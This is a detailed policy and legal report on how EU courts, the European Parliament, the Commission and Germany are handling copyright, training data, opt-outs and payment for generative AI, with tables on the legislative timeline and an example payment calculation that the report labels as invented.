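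A long verbatim passage is very strong evidence that a model has seen the text before. If a model that has never seen a lyric gives the correct next word a probability of 10% at every step, its chance of producing 50 correct words in a row is 1 in 10⁵⁰, so coincidence is not a serious explanation at that length. But the claimant has to switch off the chatbot's web search first, because the chatbot may otherwise have looked the lyric up.

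This method is most effective for famous works, which often appear on thousands of web pages. A songwriter with one modest hit may get nothing recognisable out of the model, even if the developer copied every song she wrote. Statistical tests can check for subtler signs, such as whether the model predicts her lyrics better than similar lyrics that cannot have been in its training data. For a single work, the difference is usually too small to be convincing.

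Recitation also does not show where the developer found the text. If a songwriter opted out on her own website, the developer may have taken the lyrics from a fan site that had no opt-out. She can then prove that the model contains her song, but not that anyone ignored her opt-out. Under the Munich court's approach she might still win, since the exception does not cover the memorised copy. If the model has not memorised the song, she again needs the developer's records.

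### Which country's law governs training abroad

Under EU rules, a court decides a copyright infringement claim under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. In *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, Milejska (2026) examines how these rules apply to developers outside the EU and finds that territorial copyright conflicts with the EU's wish to set global standards for AI. In Quintais's view, training is governed by the law of the place where the company makes its copies.

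For example, a company might train a music model in California, run it on servers in Frankfurt and sell songs to a user in Lyon. American law would apply to the training copies and German law to any memorised songs on the servers. French law would probably apply to recognisable songs the user receives in France. If the company moved its servers to Virginia and the model had memorised nothing, a European composer would have no obvious claim under any EU country's copyright law.

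The Suno case lets collecting societies bring claims about American training in their home courts, which avoids part of this problem, but they would still have to win under American law. An individual author can sue in the United States, where lawyers are expensive and fair use could defeat the claim. Either way, European governments have no control over the law that decides whether the author gets paid.

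Answers given to users in Europe are easier to regulate. Szpunar thinks the EU can apply the press publishers' right to Gemini's answers without breaking the territorial principle, wherever Google trained the model.

### Output that resembles no single work

Both the Munich court and Szpunar compare the output with a particular work. The Munich court found the songs' original elements recognisable in the output, while Szpunar asks whether a reader can recognise the article's form of expression. If a Suno user requests a German pop song about a summer in Hamburg and gets one whose melody and words match no existing song, GEMA has nothing to compare it with. The song may still replace one that a television producer would otherwise have licensed from a GEMA member.

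Present copyright law does not protect authors against competition as such, and Schrepel notes that Szpunar accepts this as a premise. The lack of such protection is therefore not an oversight by judges.

GEMA says the Suno judgment confirms that AI providers need licences and must pay creators appropriately. This is largely right for memorised songs, but a provider can respond by removing duplicates before training, so that the model memorises less, or by filtering out songs too close to a known melody. If the filter works, users can still get new disco songs but not "Daddy Cool", and the court's reasoning no longer supports a payment based on output. The German government's output payment would also apply to those new songs.

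### Where the courts disagree

The most important conflict is over whether the exception covers training itself. The Munich and Hamburg courts both accept that it can cover building a dataset. The Hamburg case did not involve a model, so the court did not have to rule on training. Meese reports that the Munich court excluded model training from the exception, whereas Szpunar would generally include it.

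How serious this conflict is depends on how broadly one reads the Munich judgments. On the broad reading, training always falls outside the exception, so every developer that trains on protected works in Germany needs licences. Morrison Foerster describes the Suno ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the exception does not cover memorisation. On that reading, a developer could train without a licence as long as the model does not retain the works. The narrower reading fits the facts better, since GEMA won both cases with songs that users could retrieve. It is also compatible with Szpunar's general rule. One condition of that rule is that developers may not get around technical protection measures to reach works, so Suno could lose the exception for stream-ripping even under his more generous approach.

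Lawyers also disagree about whether a memorised work is a copy. Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that training is not in itself reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. This argument is strong for the great majority of works in a dataset, but it is hard to maintain for a lyric that the model outputs on request, because patterns detailed enough to recreate the lyric have in practice preserved its expression.

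Hamburg's appeal judges rejected the agency's opt-out clause, which was written in ordinary language, while Szpunar thinks website terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them, as KIberblick reports. He also accepts Google-Extended, a label that publishers can put in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI training. The judges' and Szpunar's positions on ordinary language are compatible if the test depends on the technology available at the time. An opt-out that was invalid in 2021 could then be valid in 2026 with the same wording, and courts would need experts to say when crawlers became good enough.

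The cases also differ on when a provider is responsible for its model's output. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because it had trained and designed the models that produced the lyrics. Szpunar would hold a chatbot provider responsible if the use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective countermeasures. A company with a good but imperfect filter would have a better defence under Szpunar's test, but he was dealing with the press publishers' right, and the Court might treat song lyrics differently.

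### What the Court of Justice could settle without a new law

The Court could resolve most of these conflicts by interpreting the existing directives. It could decide that a memorised work is a copy, that the exception covers training only where nothing is memorised, and that an opt-out must meet a particular technical standard. Such rulings would bind courts in all 27 member states and apply to past training too, unless the Court limited their effect.

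The EU's Court of Justice may not rule on AI training in the Google case. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the judges could avoid deciding whether a model is itself a copy, and Szpunar's advice would let them avoid the issue of training entirely. The next opportunity could come from Kneschke. As a court of last instance, Germany's Federal Court of Justice must refer any question of EU law that it needs answered, unless the answer is already clear. A referral takes time. The Hungarian questions arrived in spring 2025, according to IP STARS, and Szpunar's opinion came about a year and a half later.

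Judges could also make proof easier. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, a court can order a company to produce evidence if the claimant has presented the evidence reasonably available to her. The Court could decide that a photographer meets this condition by showing that a developer's crawler visited her website. But it could not give her a claim under EU law over copies made in California.

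It also could not introduce a fee for lawful training. As Schrepel notes, Szpunar himself mentions that a tariff may work better than individual licences where these cost too much to negotiate. Judges can require a developer to get permission and award damages if it did not, but only legislators can set up a tariff for a use that authors cannot refuse.

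## The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026

The European Parliament took a position on payment for AI training eight months before the fifteen governments did. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the resolution and steered it through Parliament as rapporteur.

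### An opinion, not a bill

An own-initiative resolution sets out Parliament's opinion on a subject without a Commission proposal. A committee and then the plenary vote on it, as with a bill. But it creates no rights or duties, and the Commission can decline to act on it.

Parliament could have used its treaty power to formally request a proposal, and the Commission would then have had to give reasons if it refused. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also promised in 2019 to answer such requests with a legislative act. A formal request needs a majority of all members, or 361 of 720. The 460 votes for the resolution would have been enough, though some members who supported a non-binding text might not have supported a request for a bill.

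In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission says it will "explore the need" for changes to copyright law or for additional measures, but it does not promise a bill. The resolution left room for this answer. In paragraph 2, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) call current law insufficient and ask for an additional legal framework, but in paragraph 15 they ask for an assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The wording in paragraph 15 comes from Voss's first draft, and the committee kept it when it added the stronger demand in paragraph 2.

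### From draft to plenary

The legal affairs committee first discussed the report at a workshop on 4 June 2025, and Voss's draft followed on 27 June. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, Voss (2025) argued that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover generative training. He proposed either creating a separate exception or widening the existing one, with an opt-out in both cases. Authors could no longer have argued that developers always need permission, but they would have gained immediate payment and much stronger transparency rules.

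Authors' groups supported the payment but objected to the conditions attached to it. *Authors’ Rights Initiative (Germany) about MEP Axel Voss’ draft report* criticised the burden of central registration and the weak treatment of past infringements. By 16 September, MEPs had tabled at least 370 amendments, which fill the 193 pages of the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2025).

| Subject | Voss's draft, June 2025 | Adopted text, March 2026 |
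|---|---|---|
| Training exception | New or wider exception, with an opt-out | Clarify the present rules and add a licensing framework |
| Provider fails to disclose | Irrebuttable presumption of use | Rebuttable presumption of use |
| Payment | Immediate duty to pay until reform | Examine payment for past uses; no flat-rate global licence |
| Opt-outs | Central register at EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office | Assess tools in a few standard formats; earlier opt-outs stay valid |
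| News media | A recital on fair selection of sources | Four paragraphs on control, consent and compensation |
| Training abroad | Recitals only | A paragraph that would bar non-compliant models from the EU market |

The committee made these changes before its vote on 28 January 2026, and the plenary left the committee's demands unchanged. The committee's roll call in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* shows 17 votes in favour, three against and two abstentions. Members of six political groups voted in favour, from The Left to the conservative ECR. Henrik Dahl, a member of Voss's own group, voted against. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had recommended rejection two days before the committee vote in *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026).

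Voss's explanatory statement still proposes a flat fee of 5 to 7% of AI companies' worldwide turnover. Parliament has not adopted that figure, because MEPs do not vote on the rapporteur's explanatory statement.

### A list of every work

MEPs want AI providers to publish or file an itemised list of all the protected content they used in training. The summary that the AI Act requires gives no more detail than domain names, and the Commission has concluded that the Act cannot require more, so an itemised list would need new legislation. Under the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an intermediary such as EUIPO could notify rightholders. A photographer might then learn, without searching billions of entries, that a developer had used forty of her pictures.

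Such a list is hard to compile because copyright arises without registration, which leaves no complete record of who owns what. A developer can list files and web addresses, but it often can't tell who took a picture or whether a short product description is original enough to be protected. EUIPO would have the same difficulty when it tried to notify copyright owners. Fingerprinting would help if photographers gave the office copies of their pictures to match against the list, but the office could then notify only those photographers.

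MEPs would extend the duty to deployers, the companies that use an AI system in their business. A hotel chain with a booking chatbot, for example, has never seen the model's training data and could only pass on what the provider disclosed. The duty would also cover pages that chatbots fetch while they answer. Because chatbots fetch pages continuously, MEPs also want crawlers to identify themselves and companies to keep detailed records of their crawling.

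Developers mainly object that a full list would reveal how they build their datasets. Parliament's answer is inconsistent. In a recital, MEPs reject the idea that mere information about which third-party content a company used is a trade secret, but in paragraph 12 they ask the Commission to take trade secrets into account. The itemised list also appears only in the recitals. In paragraph 12, MEPs ask more loosely for "transparency and source documentation", and the Commission could probably meet that request with something much shorter.

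### When a provider does not disclose

If a provider had not fully met these transparency duties, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work. An illustrator could then sue without first getting the model to reproduce her drawings. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used them. If she won, the provider would also pay her reasonable legal costs. The French senators' bill would instead apply the presumption when some indication makes the use of her work plausible.

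Under Voss's irrebuttable version, the illustrator would have won this point even if the provider could prove it had never downloaded her drawings. This would have penalised providers for secrecy, with part of the penalty paid to people whose work they had not used. In his explanatory statement, Voss himself urged great caution about reversing the burden of proof.

Even a rebuttable presumption could be harsh on developers if they also had to provide an itemised list of the works they used. A developer that disclosed all but one million of the five billion pictures it used would not have "fully complied", so any illustrator could invoke the presumption, including one whose drawings it never used. A bill could limit the presumption to serious gaps, or to the kind of material missing from the list.

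As under the French bill, the presumption would establish only that the developer used the drawings, not that it infringed copyright. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*, blurs this distinction by saying that a lack of transparency could itself count as infringement. The Commission does not mention the presumption in its reply, but it promises to look into other ways to help rightholders get information and enforce their rights.

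### Licences for the future and payment for the past

MEPs rely on voluntary licences for future training. Collecting societies would negotiate these licences sector by sector with EUIPO's support, and individual creators and small companies would have access to them. A songwriter could license her work through GEMA, negotiate alone or refuse. Under paragraph 19, rightholders must remain free to decide whether to license and at what price, which is incompatible with a remuneration right that replaces consent.

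But AI companies would also be free to refuse. A developer has little reason to buy a licence for works it can copy under the text-and-data-mining exception. Even where it needs permission, it can train a good model without licensing every newspaper archive on offer. Voss expected the licensing market to leave out rightholders with little bargaining power, and thought that probably only flat fees or stronger collective bargaining would help them. Parliament chose collective bargaining, which is likely to work better in music, where large collecting societies already exist, than for bloggers.

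Paragraph 21 covers past training separately, because nobody can refuse a use that has already happened. MEPs ask the Commission to examine whether providers could pay immediately for past uses where no licensing market could yet develop. At Voss's rate, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion would owe €500 million to €700 million, if the fee were annual. But Parliament opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment and wants providers and rightsholders to negotiate the value of the content. They would probably need some kind of standard rate to do this for millions of works already used.

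If the past copying was lawful, a new charge would make companies pay for what the law had let them do for free, and they would probably challenge it as retroactive. If it was unlawful, rightholders can already claim damages, and a modest standard payment might let companies pay less than they owe. A recital in the resolution addresses this second risk by stating that new licences should not count as redress for past unauthorised use. The Commission responded to paragraph 21 with plans to make licensing easier and did not mention payment for past uses.

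### Control and compensation for news media

The resolution's most detailed demands concern news publishers. They could exclude their articles from training, and AI companies would need their express consent for other uses, such as retrieving an article to answer a question. The second rule is an opt-in, so it would protect a newspaper that had done nothing. MEPs suggest that the Commission explore extending the press publishers' right to these uses. Collecting societies might be presumed to represent publishers, who could still choose to license individually.

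Parliament also wants the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets from which they "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue". Suppose visits to a regional newspaper's site fall from 100,000 a day to 70,000 after a search engine starts answering questions directly. The newspaper would have to show how much of the fall was due to those answers rather than, say, a new paywall or readers moving to video. A small newsroom could hardly do that without data from the search company.

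Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot that reports only facts may take readers from a newspaper without infringing its copyright. Payment for lost visits would therefore compensate the newspaper for competition, and would need a justification outside copyright, such as MEPs' argument that local journalism is valuable to democracy.

In one recital, MEPs want AI systems to take in the "full spectrum" of press publications so that they do not favour some over others. This would further complicate the bargaining, because if a company had to include every newspaper and also needed each one's consent, any publisher could hold out for a very high price.

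### Models trained outside the EU

Under paragraph 16, EU copyright law would apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. A company that had copied European newspapers in California despite their opt-outs could not offer the resulting model in Germany, even if American law allowed the copying. Paragraph 16 goes well beyond recital 106 of the AI Act, which MEPs cite in support, because that recital concerns only a provider's copyright policy.

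The main objection is that copyright is territorial, a principle underlying the international copyright treaties. MEPs themselves add that their reading must comply with international law. It would be safer to draft the rule as a condition for selling a model in the EU, much as the EU can refuse a toy that fails its safety standards without regulating the foreign factory. But the European Commission would then have to decide how serious a breach justifies a ban. Removing a model that millions of Europeans use because its developer missed one website's opt-out would be disproportionate. The Commission does not address paragraph 16 in its reply.

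### The culture committee's recommendation

On 1 December 2026 Parliament's culture committee adopted its own recommendation by 21 votes, with three abstentions (Schlinger 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). It concerns the Commission's planned AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors, which is due in the first half of 2027 (European Commission, *Supporting AI Adoption in Europe’s Cultural and Creative Sectors, including media*). The recommendation is another own-initiative text, and the plenary still has to vote on it.

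The committee repeats the call for a transparent licensing market and adds that the Commission should assess how AI affects market concentration and the bargaining power of authors and independent companies. That assessment would help to show whether voluntary licensing can work for anyone other than large publishers and record companies. The committee also wants publicly funded AI projects to comply fully with copyright and transparency rules. Public funders could probably act on this soon, since they can write such conditions into grant agreements without a new copyright law.

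The committee's rapporteur, the Portuguese Christian Democrat Hélder Sousa Silva, is more cautious about legislation than the fifteen governments. He wants to enforce existing rules, identify clear gaps and call for targeted bills where appropriate. He also wants authors to keep the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training.

### What the November note takes up

The governments took up Parliament's general demands for payment, transparency and better enforcement. They were clearer than Parliament about legislation, asking for a bill without first asking for an assessment. Press reports of the November note do not mention an itemised list, a presumption of use, payment for past training, collective licences, special rules for news media or a ban on models trained abroad in breach of EU copyright rules. Some of these may be in the full text, but Weimer's office did not highlight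 them.

Parliament and the states could disagree over consent. The thirteen states behind the appeal of 3 December want the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration. This would fit Parliament's resolution fairly well if authors also kept their right to refuse. If it replaced that right, it would contradict paragraph 19, and the Council would need Parliament's agreement to pass it.

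## The Commission's consultation and its plan for a bill

When the fifteen governments asked for a bill on 20 November, the Commission had already been preparing one for six months. It had begun reviewing the 2019 copyright directive, consulted twice on new rules and published its plans for 2027. The governments could still influence whether this work leads to a binding law and whether that law makes AI companies pay.

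### The review of the 2019 directive

The directive requires the Commission to review it, starting no earlier than June 2026. It set no deadline, so the Commission could have put the review off indefinitely, as Wolters Kluwer's *Europe’s next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* points out. Instead, the Commission opened two consultations in May. One was a survey on how the directive had worked in practice, open until 14 June. The other was a call for evidence, an early step towards an EU law, open from 13 May to 25 June.

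In the survey, the Commission asked how far rightholders had used the opt-out. It also asked whether AI developers should be able to train on out-of-commerce works, such as old novels that are no longer sold and that libraries may put online under the directive. Wolters Kluwer thinks the research exception probably already allows such training, and takes the question as a sign that this could change. Restricting it would make it harder to build public AI models, with little obvious gain for authors whose books no longer earn anything.

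The European Commission told Parliament that the review also covers the impact and current relevance of the text-and-data-mining exceptions. The Commission could therefore still propose narrowing them.

The call for evidence had two aims that are hard to reconcile. The Commission wanted to improve licensing, enforcement and creators' pay while "making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content", quoted in Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). The November note similarly combines payment with lawful access.

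In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission promises to explore measures that make licences easier to conclude, to support AI providers' "legitimate access to high-quality content". A company would get this access through a licence. If the fifteen states took their wording on "access" from the Commission, they may also mean licensed access, which would leave less room for copying without permission.

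### What the 432 responses asked for

Open Future used a language model to classify the 432 published responses and warns that its counts are approximate. It counted 241 from rightholders and 33 from the AI and technology industry. Almost none came from the digital rights and consumer groups that had been central to the dispute over the 2019 directive.

| Position | Submissions in favour |
|---|---:|
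| AI developers disclose the individual works they used | 185 |
| Shared registries, identifiers and other rights data | 155 |
| Direct licensing between rightholders and AI companies | 125 |
| Keep the text-and-data-mining exception but strengthen the opt-out | 105 |
| Licensing through collecting societies | 76 |
| Exclude generative AI training from the exception | 72 |
| No new payment mechanism | 40 |
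| Statutory levy on AI providers | 7 |

Only 13 submissions argued for summaries instead of disclosure of individual works. Open Future concludes that transparency is the option on which the Commission would meet the least resistance. The agreement is probably weaker than it appears, because few technology companies answered and they would have to compile the lists of works.

A levy had hardly any support, although the thirteen states behind the appeal of 3 December want the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment. Support for a levy may have been undercounted. Initiative Urheberrecht, the umbrella group for German authors and performers, asks in *432 reactions!* (2026) for a remuneration system that covers both training and output and keeps the individual opt-out. The French AI developer Mistral also proposed a levy on commercial AI revenue to cover the first, broad stage of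 training, with licences for later fine-tuning and for content that a chatbot retrieves.

Open Future wants a levy, so it had no reason to understate the support for one. Its view that only payment at the point of commercial use can satisfy both of the Commission's aims deserves more caution, because Open Future is the one proposing such a payment.

### The targeted consultation

The Commission opened the second round on 29 September and invited answers from rightholders, AI providers, collecting societies, organisers of live events, researchers, national authorities and consumer groups, among others. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis et la voie* gave the deadline as 3 November. But in *Silence Has a Cost*, posted on 28 October, Wyber (2026) urged libraries and researchers to answer by 10 November, so the Commission probably extended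 the deadline by a week. Germany used its answer to propose the output payment.

The questionnaire for the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has six subject pages. Three deal with AI: a general page on generative AI, one on "licensing and enforcement of copyright and related rights", and one on "AI generated imitations of performers". The Commission's announcement lists AI as one of four subjects. The word "potential" in the consultation's title shows that the Commission had not yet committed to acting.

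### Licensing and enforcement against AI providers

The options the Commission suggested in May were milder than many rightholders wanted. According to Wolters Kluwer, they included more information about the content AI companies use, mediation or arbitration in licensing disputes, and steps towards appropriate remuneration.

A mediator helps a publisher and an AI company reach a deal, but either can walk out, and the company probably would if it were allowed to copy the publisher's articles anyway. An arbitrator can set a price that binds both. If the publisher could start arbitration without the company's agreement, it could make the company pay. If the company could also start arbitration alone, it might obtain an archive that the publisher did not want to license. Compulsory arbitration would then work much like a remuneration right, and it would conflict with Parliament's demand that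 rightholders decide whether to license and at what price.

The European Commission has promised to evaluate whether current law can limit the harm to news publishers that lose readers to chatbots, and how far the press publishers' right has helped publishers get paid online.

### Imitations of performers

Suppose a studio clones a dubbing actor's voice from twenty minutes of old recordings. Copying the recordings may infringe her rights. But the sentences generated with the clone contain no part of any performance she gave, and copyright does not protect a voice as such. The AI Act requires the studio to disclose a deepfake, but that requirement does not give her a right to stop it.

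The European Commission has left open whether the remedy belongs in copyright, personality rights or AI law. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of that name, favours personality rights in its *Key Issues* (2026) because it considers them better suited to protecting a person's autonomy. Initiative Urheberrecht wants standalone protection for performers. According to Wolters Kluwer, Denmark raised the protection of people's images during its 2025 Council presidency and got a mixed response from other governments.

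### Live events and foreign recordings

A football match loses most of its commercial value when it ends, so removing an illegal stream the next morning achieves little. The Commission is considering stronger remedies and better cooperation across borders.

The history of this subject helps explain why the fifteen states asked specifically for a legislative proposal. In 2021 Parliament called for legislation against illegal streams of live sport. The Commission responded in 2023 with a non-binding recommendation, and in 2026 it was consulting on the problem again.

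The page on recordings by non-EU nationals concerns the fees that radio stations pay to performers and producers. American stations pay no such fee for ordinary broadcasts, so a French singer gets nothing when a station in Ohio plays her record. An American singer can still claim a fee when a Dutch station plays his. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that only the EU's legislators, not individual member states, can exclude foreign performers from these fees. The Commission is considering material reciprocity, under which European stations would pay another country's nationals only if that country's stations pay Europeans.

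Any new payment from AI companies would raise a similar question. Americans wrote much of the English text in training datasets, so a large part of the money could leave Europe. International copyright treaties generally require countries to treat foreign authors like their own, which may prevent the EU from reserving the payments for Europeans.

### Research

The Commission is considering a research exception that would be the same in every member state. It may also propose a secondary publication right, which would let researchers republish their articles in open repositories. Open Future counts 73 submissions in favour of such changes and 58 against, of which 57 came from rightholders.

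AI companies could gain from a wider research exception, because rightholders cannot opt out of text and data mining for research. Initiative Urheberrecht cites the Hamburg case over LAION's dataset as an example of how the distinction between research and commerce can weaken. Creative Commons wants the new exception to have no commercial restriction, so that universities can work with companies. Depending on the drafting, a company with a university partner might then be allowed to train on works whose owners have opted out. That would make a stronger opt-out elsewhere in the same bill less useful to rightholders.

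### What the 2027 work programme promises

On 4 November the European Commission published its plans for the coming year, *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). In the passage on technology, the Commission promises a "broader digital transformation package" and pledges to "support creators" and safeguard human creativity. The passage does not mention copyright or payment by AI companies. The sentence on creators probably refers to the AI strategy for the cultural sectors, which is also due in 2027, because it closely resembles the description of that strategy.

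Cornelißen nevertheless reports that the programme schedules a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027. No other account confirms that date, and it would only be a target, because a work programme does not bind the Commission to its dates. The expected date has already moved later. In May, MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported a possible proposal in early 2027, and Initiative Urheberrecht expected one in the first quarter. By late November the Commission had published no draft.

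The bill's working title, "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", suggests that it would be a directive, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026). But the Commission also left non-legislative action open in the call for evidence, so a bill is likely but not certain.

The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, handles copyright and reports to Henna Virkkunen. The research department, under Ekaterina Zaharieva, has studied the research exception separately, and Wolters Kluwer considers it unclear which of the two would lead on future legislation. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for culture, deals with the ministers who made the November request but does not run the department that drafts copyright bills. All 27 commissioners, including the president, adopt a proposal together.

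### From proposal to rules in force

Before proposing a bill, the Commission has to assess the likely effects of its options, and an internal scrutiny board normally has to approve that assessment. Once the Commission has proposed the bill, Parliament and the Council negotiate. The table shows how long the 2019 directive took and what the same pace would mean for a bill published on 30 June 2027, the last day of the second quarter.

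| Step | 2019 directive | Same pace from 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the bill | 14 September 2016 | 30 June 2027 |
| Member states agree a negotiating position | 25 May 2018 | March 2029 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 12 September 2018 | June 2029 |
| Negotiators reach a compromise | 13 February 2019 | November 2029 |
| Council gives final approval | 15 April 2019 | January 2030 |
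| Deadline for national laws | 7 June 2021 | March 2032 |

Adoption took 31 months, and member states then had almost 26 more months to change their laws. A photographer hoping to be paid under a new directive might therefore wait until 2032, unless legislators set a shorter deadline.

A bill that moved at the pace of the 2019 copyright directive might not pass before the next European elections, in June 2029. Parliament usually holds its last votes before an election in April, so a bill proposed in the second quarter of 2027 would have 22 to 24 months to pass. A new Parliament can continue unfinished work, but often with a different rapporteur, and the next Commission could withdraw the bill.

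The EU can move much faster. The AI omnibus was in force about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But the omnibus mainly postponed obligations that would otherwise have taken effect in August 2026, so everyone had a reason to hurry. Payment for AI training has no such deadline, and governments and Parliament have yet to agree on whether authors could refuse to have their work used for training.

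Putting a directive into national law can add further delay. In July 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states that had not fully done so with the copyright directive. Poland finished in September 2024, eight years after the original proposal and almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. By then its government had drafted and dropped a clause excluding generative AI from the text-and-data-mining exception.

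## Germany's proposal to charge for AI output

In its answer to the Commission's consultation, the German government proposes that an EU law require AI providers to pay when their systems generate content in the EU. The other fourteen states have not endorsed this plan. The joint call by all fifteen asked for appropriate payment but did not specify a method.

The news agency dpa reported the answer on 27 November 2026. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had already outlined the idea on 9 November at the 14th Urheberrechtskonferenz, a yearly copyright conference in Berlin. The authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht organises the conference, and *KI Newsletter #31* (2026), from the German photographers' association FREELENS, likens it to a national party congress for copyright, so Hubig was speaking to a friendly audience. The government had not published its answer by 28 November, according to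 Cornelißen, and no public version had come to light by early December. The details below come from press reports and quotations of Hubig's speech.

### From generated song to payment

AI providers would have to pay when a model produces content that competes with human works, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Hubig put it more broadly in her speech, saying she wanted to tie payment to the place where the AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". Providers would therefore owe payment even for a new disco song that resembles no existing one.

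Under the proposal, the provider of the AI service would pay. *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives the music generators Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria as examples of such services. Suno is a simple case because it both trains the model and sells the service. It is harder to decide who should pay when a start-up builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's model, since both companies earn money from the same text. A bill would have to specify which company pays or split the charge between them.

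The money goes to collecting societies such as GEMA and VG Wort (the German society for writers and their publishers), which pass it on to rightholders. Only rightholders who make their works available for training free of charge get a share. Anyone who opts out can still negotiate a licence, as Warner Music did with Suno and Universal Music with Udio. It is unclear whether a photographer who does nothing has made her pictures "available", or whether she would have to register with a society. If registration were required, many of the people the government wants to help would probably miss out.

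The government also wants to make it easier for rightholders to opt out and to check whether developers respected the opt-out. This would matter more than it does now, because rightholders who opt out would lose their share.

### Proof of compliance, and news publishers

A separate part of the plan would require anyone who offers a model in the EU to prove that it complies with EU copyright law, wherever it was trained. The AI Act requires providers only to have a policy for complying. Germany's proposal is closer to the European Parliament's wish to keep non-compliant models off the EU market.

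This duty matters most to people who opt out. A novelist who refuses to let AI companies train on her book gets nothing from the output payment. Without the duty, an American company that lawfully copied the book in California could ignore her refusal and still sell the model in Europe. She would have given up the payment and gotten very little in return.

The plan's weak point is enforcement. A justice ministry spokesman did not say how the government would enforce it against Chinese providers and referred to coming consultations at EU level, according to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Urheberrecht*. Even a cooperative company could hardly prove compliance for each of billions of files, so in practice "proof" would probably mean an audit of its methods. Schwarzkopp suspects that it is already too late because so many people use tools like Suno.

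The proposal has a separate part on news publishers, with milder demands. Germany wants the Commission to examine whether EU copyright law has gaps in covering chatbot summaries of current articles, and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right. Parliament had gone further and asked for express consent.

One reason to treat news separately is that when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, the provider can log which article it used and could pay that publisher directly. Nobody can reliably identify which of the millions of novels, songs and photographs in a model's training data contributed to a given output.

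### Why charge for output

If AI services had to pay for their output, a songwriter would not have to prove that her song was in the training dataset. The collecting society would only need to know that a service generates songs and how much it earns.

Hubig also argues that a European rule about training alone would not reach far enough, because American law may govern training in the United States, as in the Suno case. EU law applies to generation in the EU, wherever the company trained its model. Senftleben (2026) makes the same case in more detail in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, arguing that the output is accessible in every country where the company offers its system, and that each prompt from a user there draws again on what the model learned from human works.

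A gap remains for output generated on servers outside the EU. If a user in Lyon requests a song from a server in Virginia, a lawyer could argue that the generation took place in Virginia. A bill could close the gap by using the user's location, as the EU's VAT rules already do for digital services sold to consumers.

Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, also thinks national parliaments are free to introduce such a payment themselves, because the EU has not yet legislated on AI output. If he is right, Germany doesn't have to wait for the Commission, but it still has reasons to. Providers could respond to a purely German charge by offering less in Germany. They would certainly argue in court that the charge was disguised compensation for text and data mining, and the 2019 directive discourages such compensation.

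### An invented example

The government has not named a rate, so the figures here are made up. Suppose a provider earns €400 million a year from users in the EU and the law sets the rate at 5%.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Provider's EU revenue | €400 million |
| Pool at 5% | €20 million |
| Left after the societies deduct 10% for their costs | €18 million |
| Half of this for writers, the rest for music, images and film | €9 million |
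| Equal share for each of 300,000 participating writers | €30 |

A novelist who allows training receives €30 from this provider, while one who opts out receives nothing from the pool but can try to sell the provider a licence herself. If she sells one for €500, she earns €470 more than the novelist who allowed training. If the provider doesn't buy a licence, she earns €30 less, but the provider is not allowed to train on her book.

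A payment of €30 a year will not keep anyone writing, but it comes from only one provider. If all providers together earned €20 billion in the EU, the same formula would give each writer €1,500 a year. The rate and the total revenue affect this amount far more than the societies' costs do. Cutting those costs from 10% to 5% would add only about €83 a year per writer.

The pool in this example depends on revenue, not on how many works developers may use. If half the writers opted out, the other half would get €60 each, and the provider would pay the same amount for access to half as many writers' works. Providers would probably ask to deduct what they spend on individual licences. If they could, a €6 million deal with one large publisher would cut the pool from €20 million to €14 million, and everyone outside that deal would bear part of its cost. Nothing reported so far indicates whether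 Germany would allow this.

### Earlier proposals

Senftleben first proposed such a payment in 2023. Staats notes in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke* that the legal scholars de la Durantaye and Walter have also argued for tying payment to output. He also refers to the report of a conference on generative AI that the justice ministry held in March 2024, so Hubig's officials had known of the idea for some time.

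Senftleben models his proposal on the fee that radio stations pay to performers and record producers. AI providers, and possibly users, would pay a collecting society for the literary and artistic content that AI systems generate. Output that copies recognisable parts of a protected work would remain illegal, and authors could still sue over it. The payment would therefore cover output that borrows only unprotected ideas, concepts and style. This makes the payment hard to justify, and he offers three possible reasons for it.

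The oldest justification is the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain. On this view, today's authors and performers jointly maintain and develop the stock of forms from which AI output comes, so they may collectively charge for its exploitation. The second justification is based on how AI models work. Training leaves abstract traces of human works in the model, and every prompt activates them. Legislators could create a right over this activation that entitles authors to payment but does not let them forbid it.

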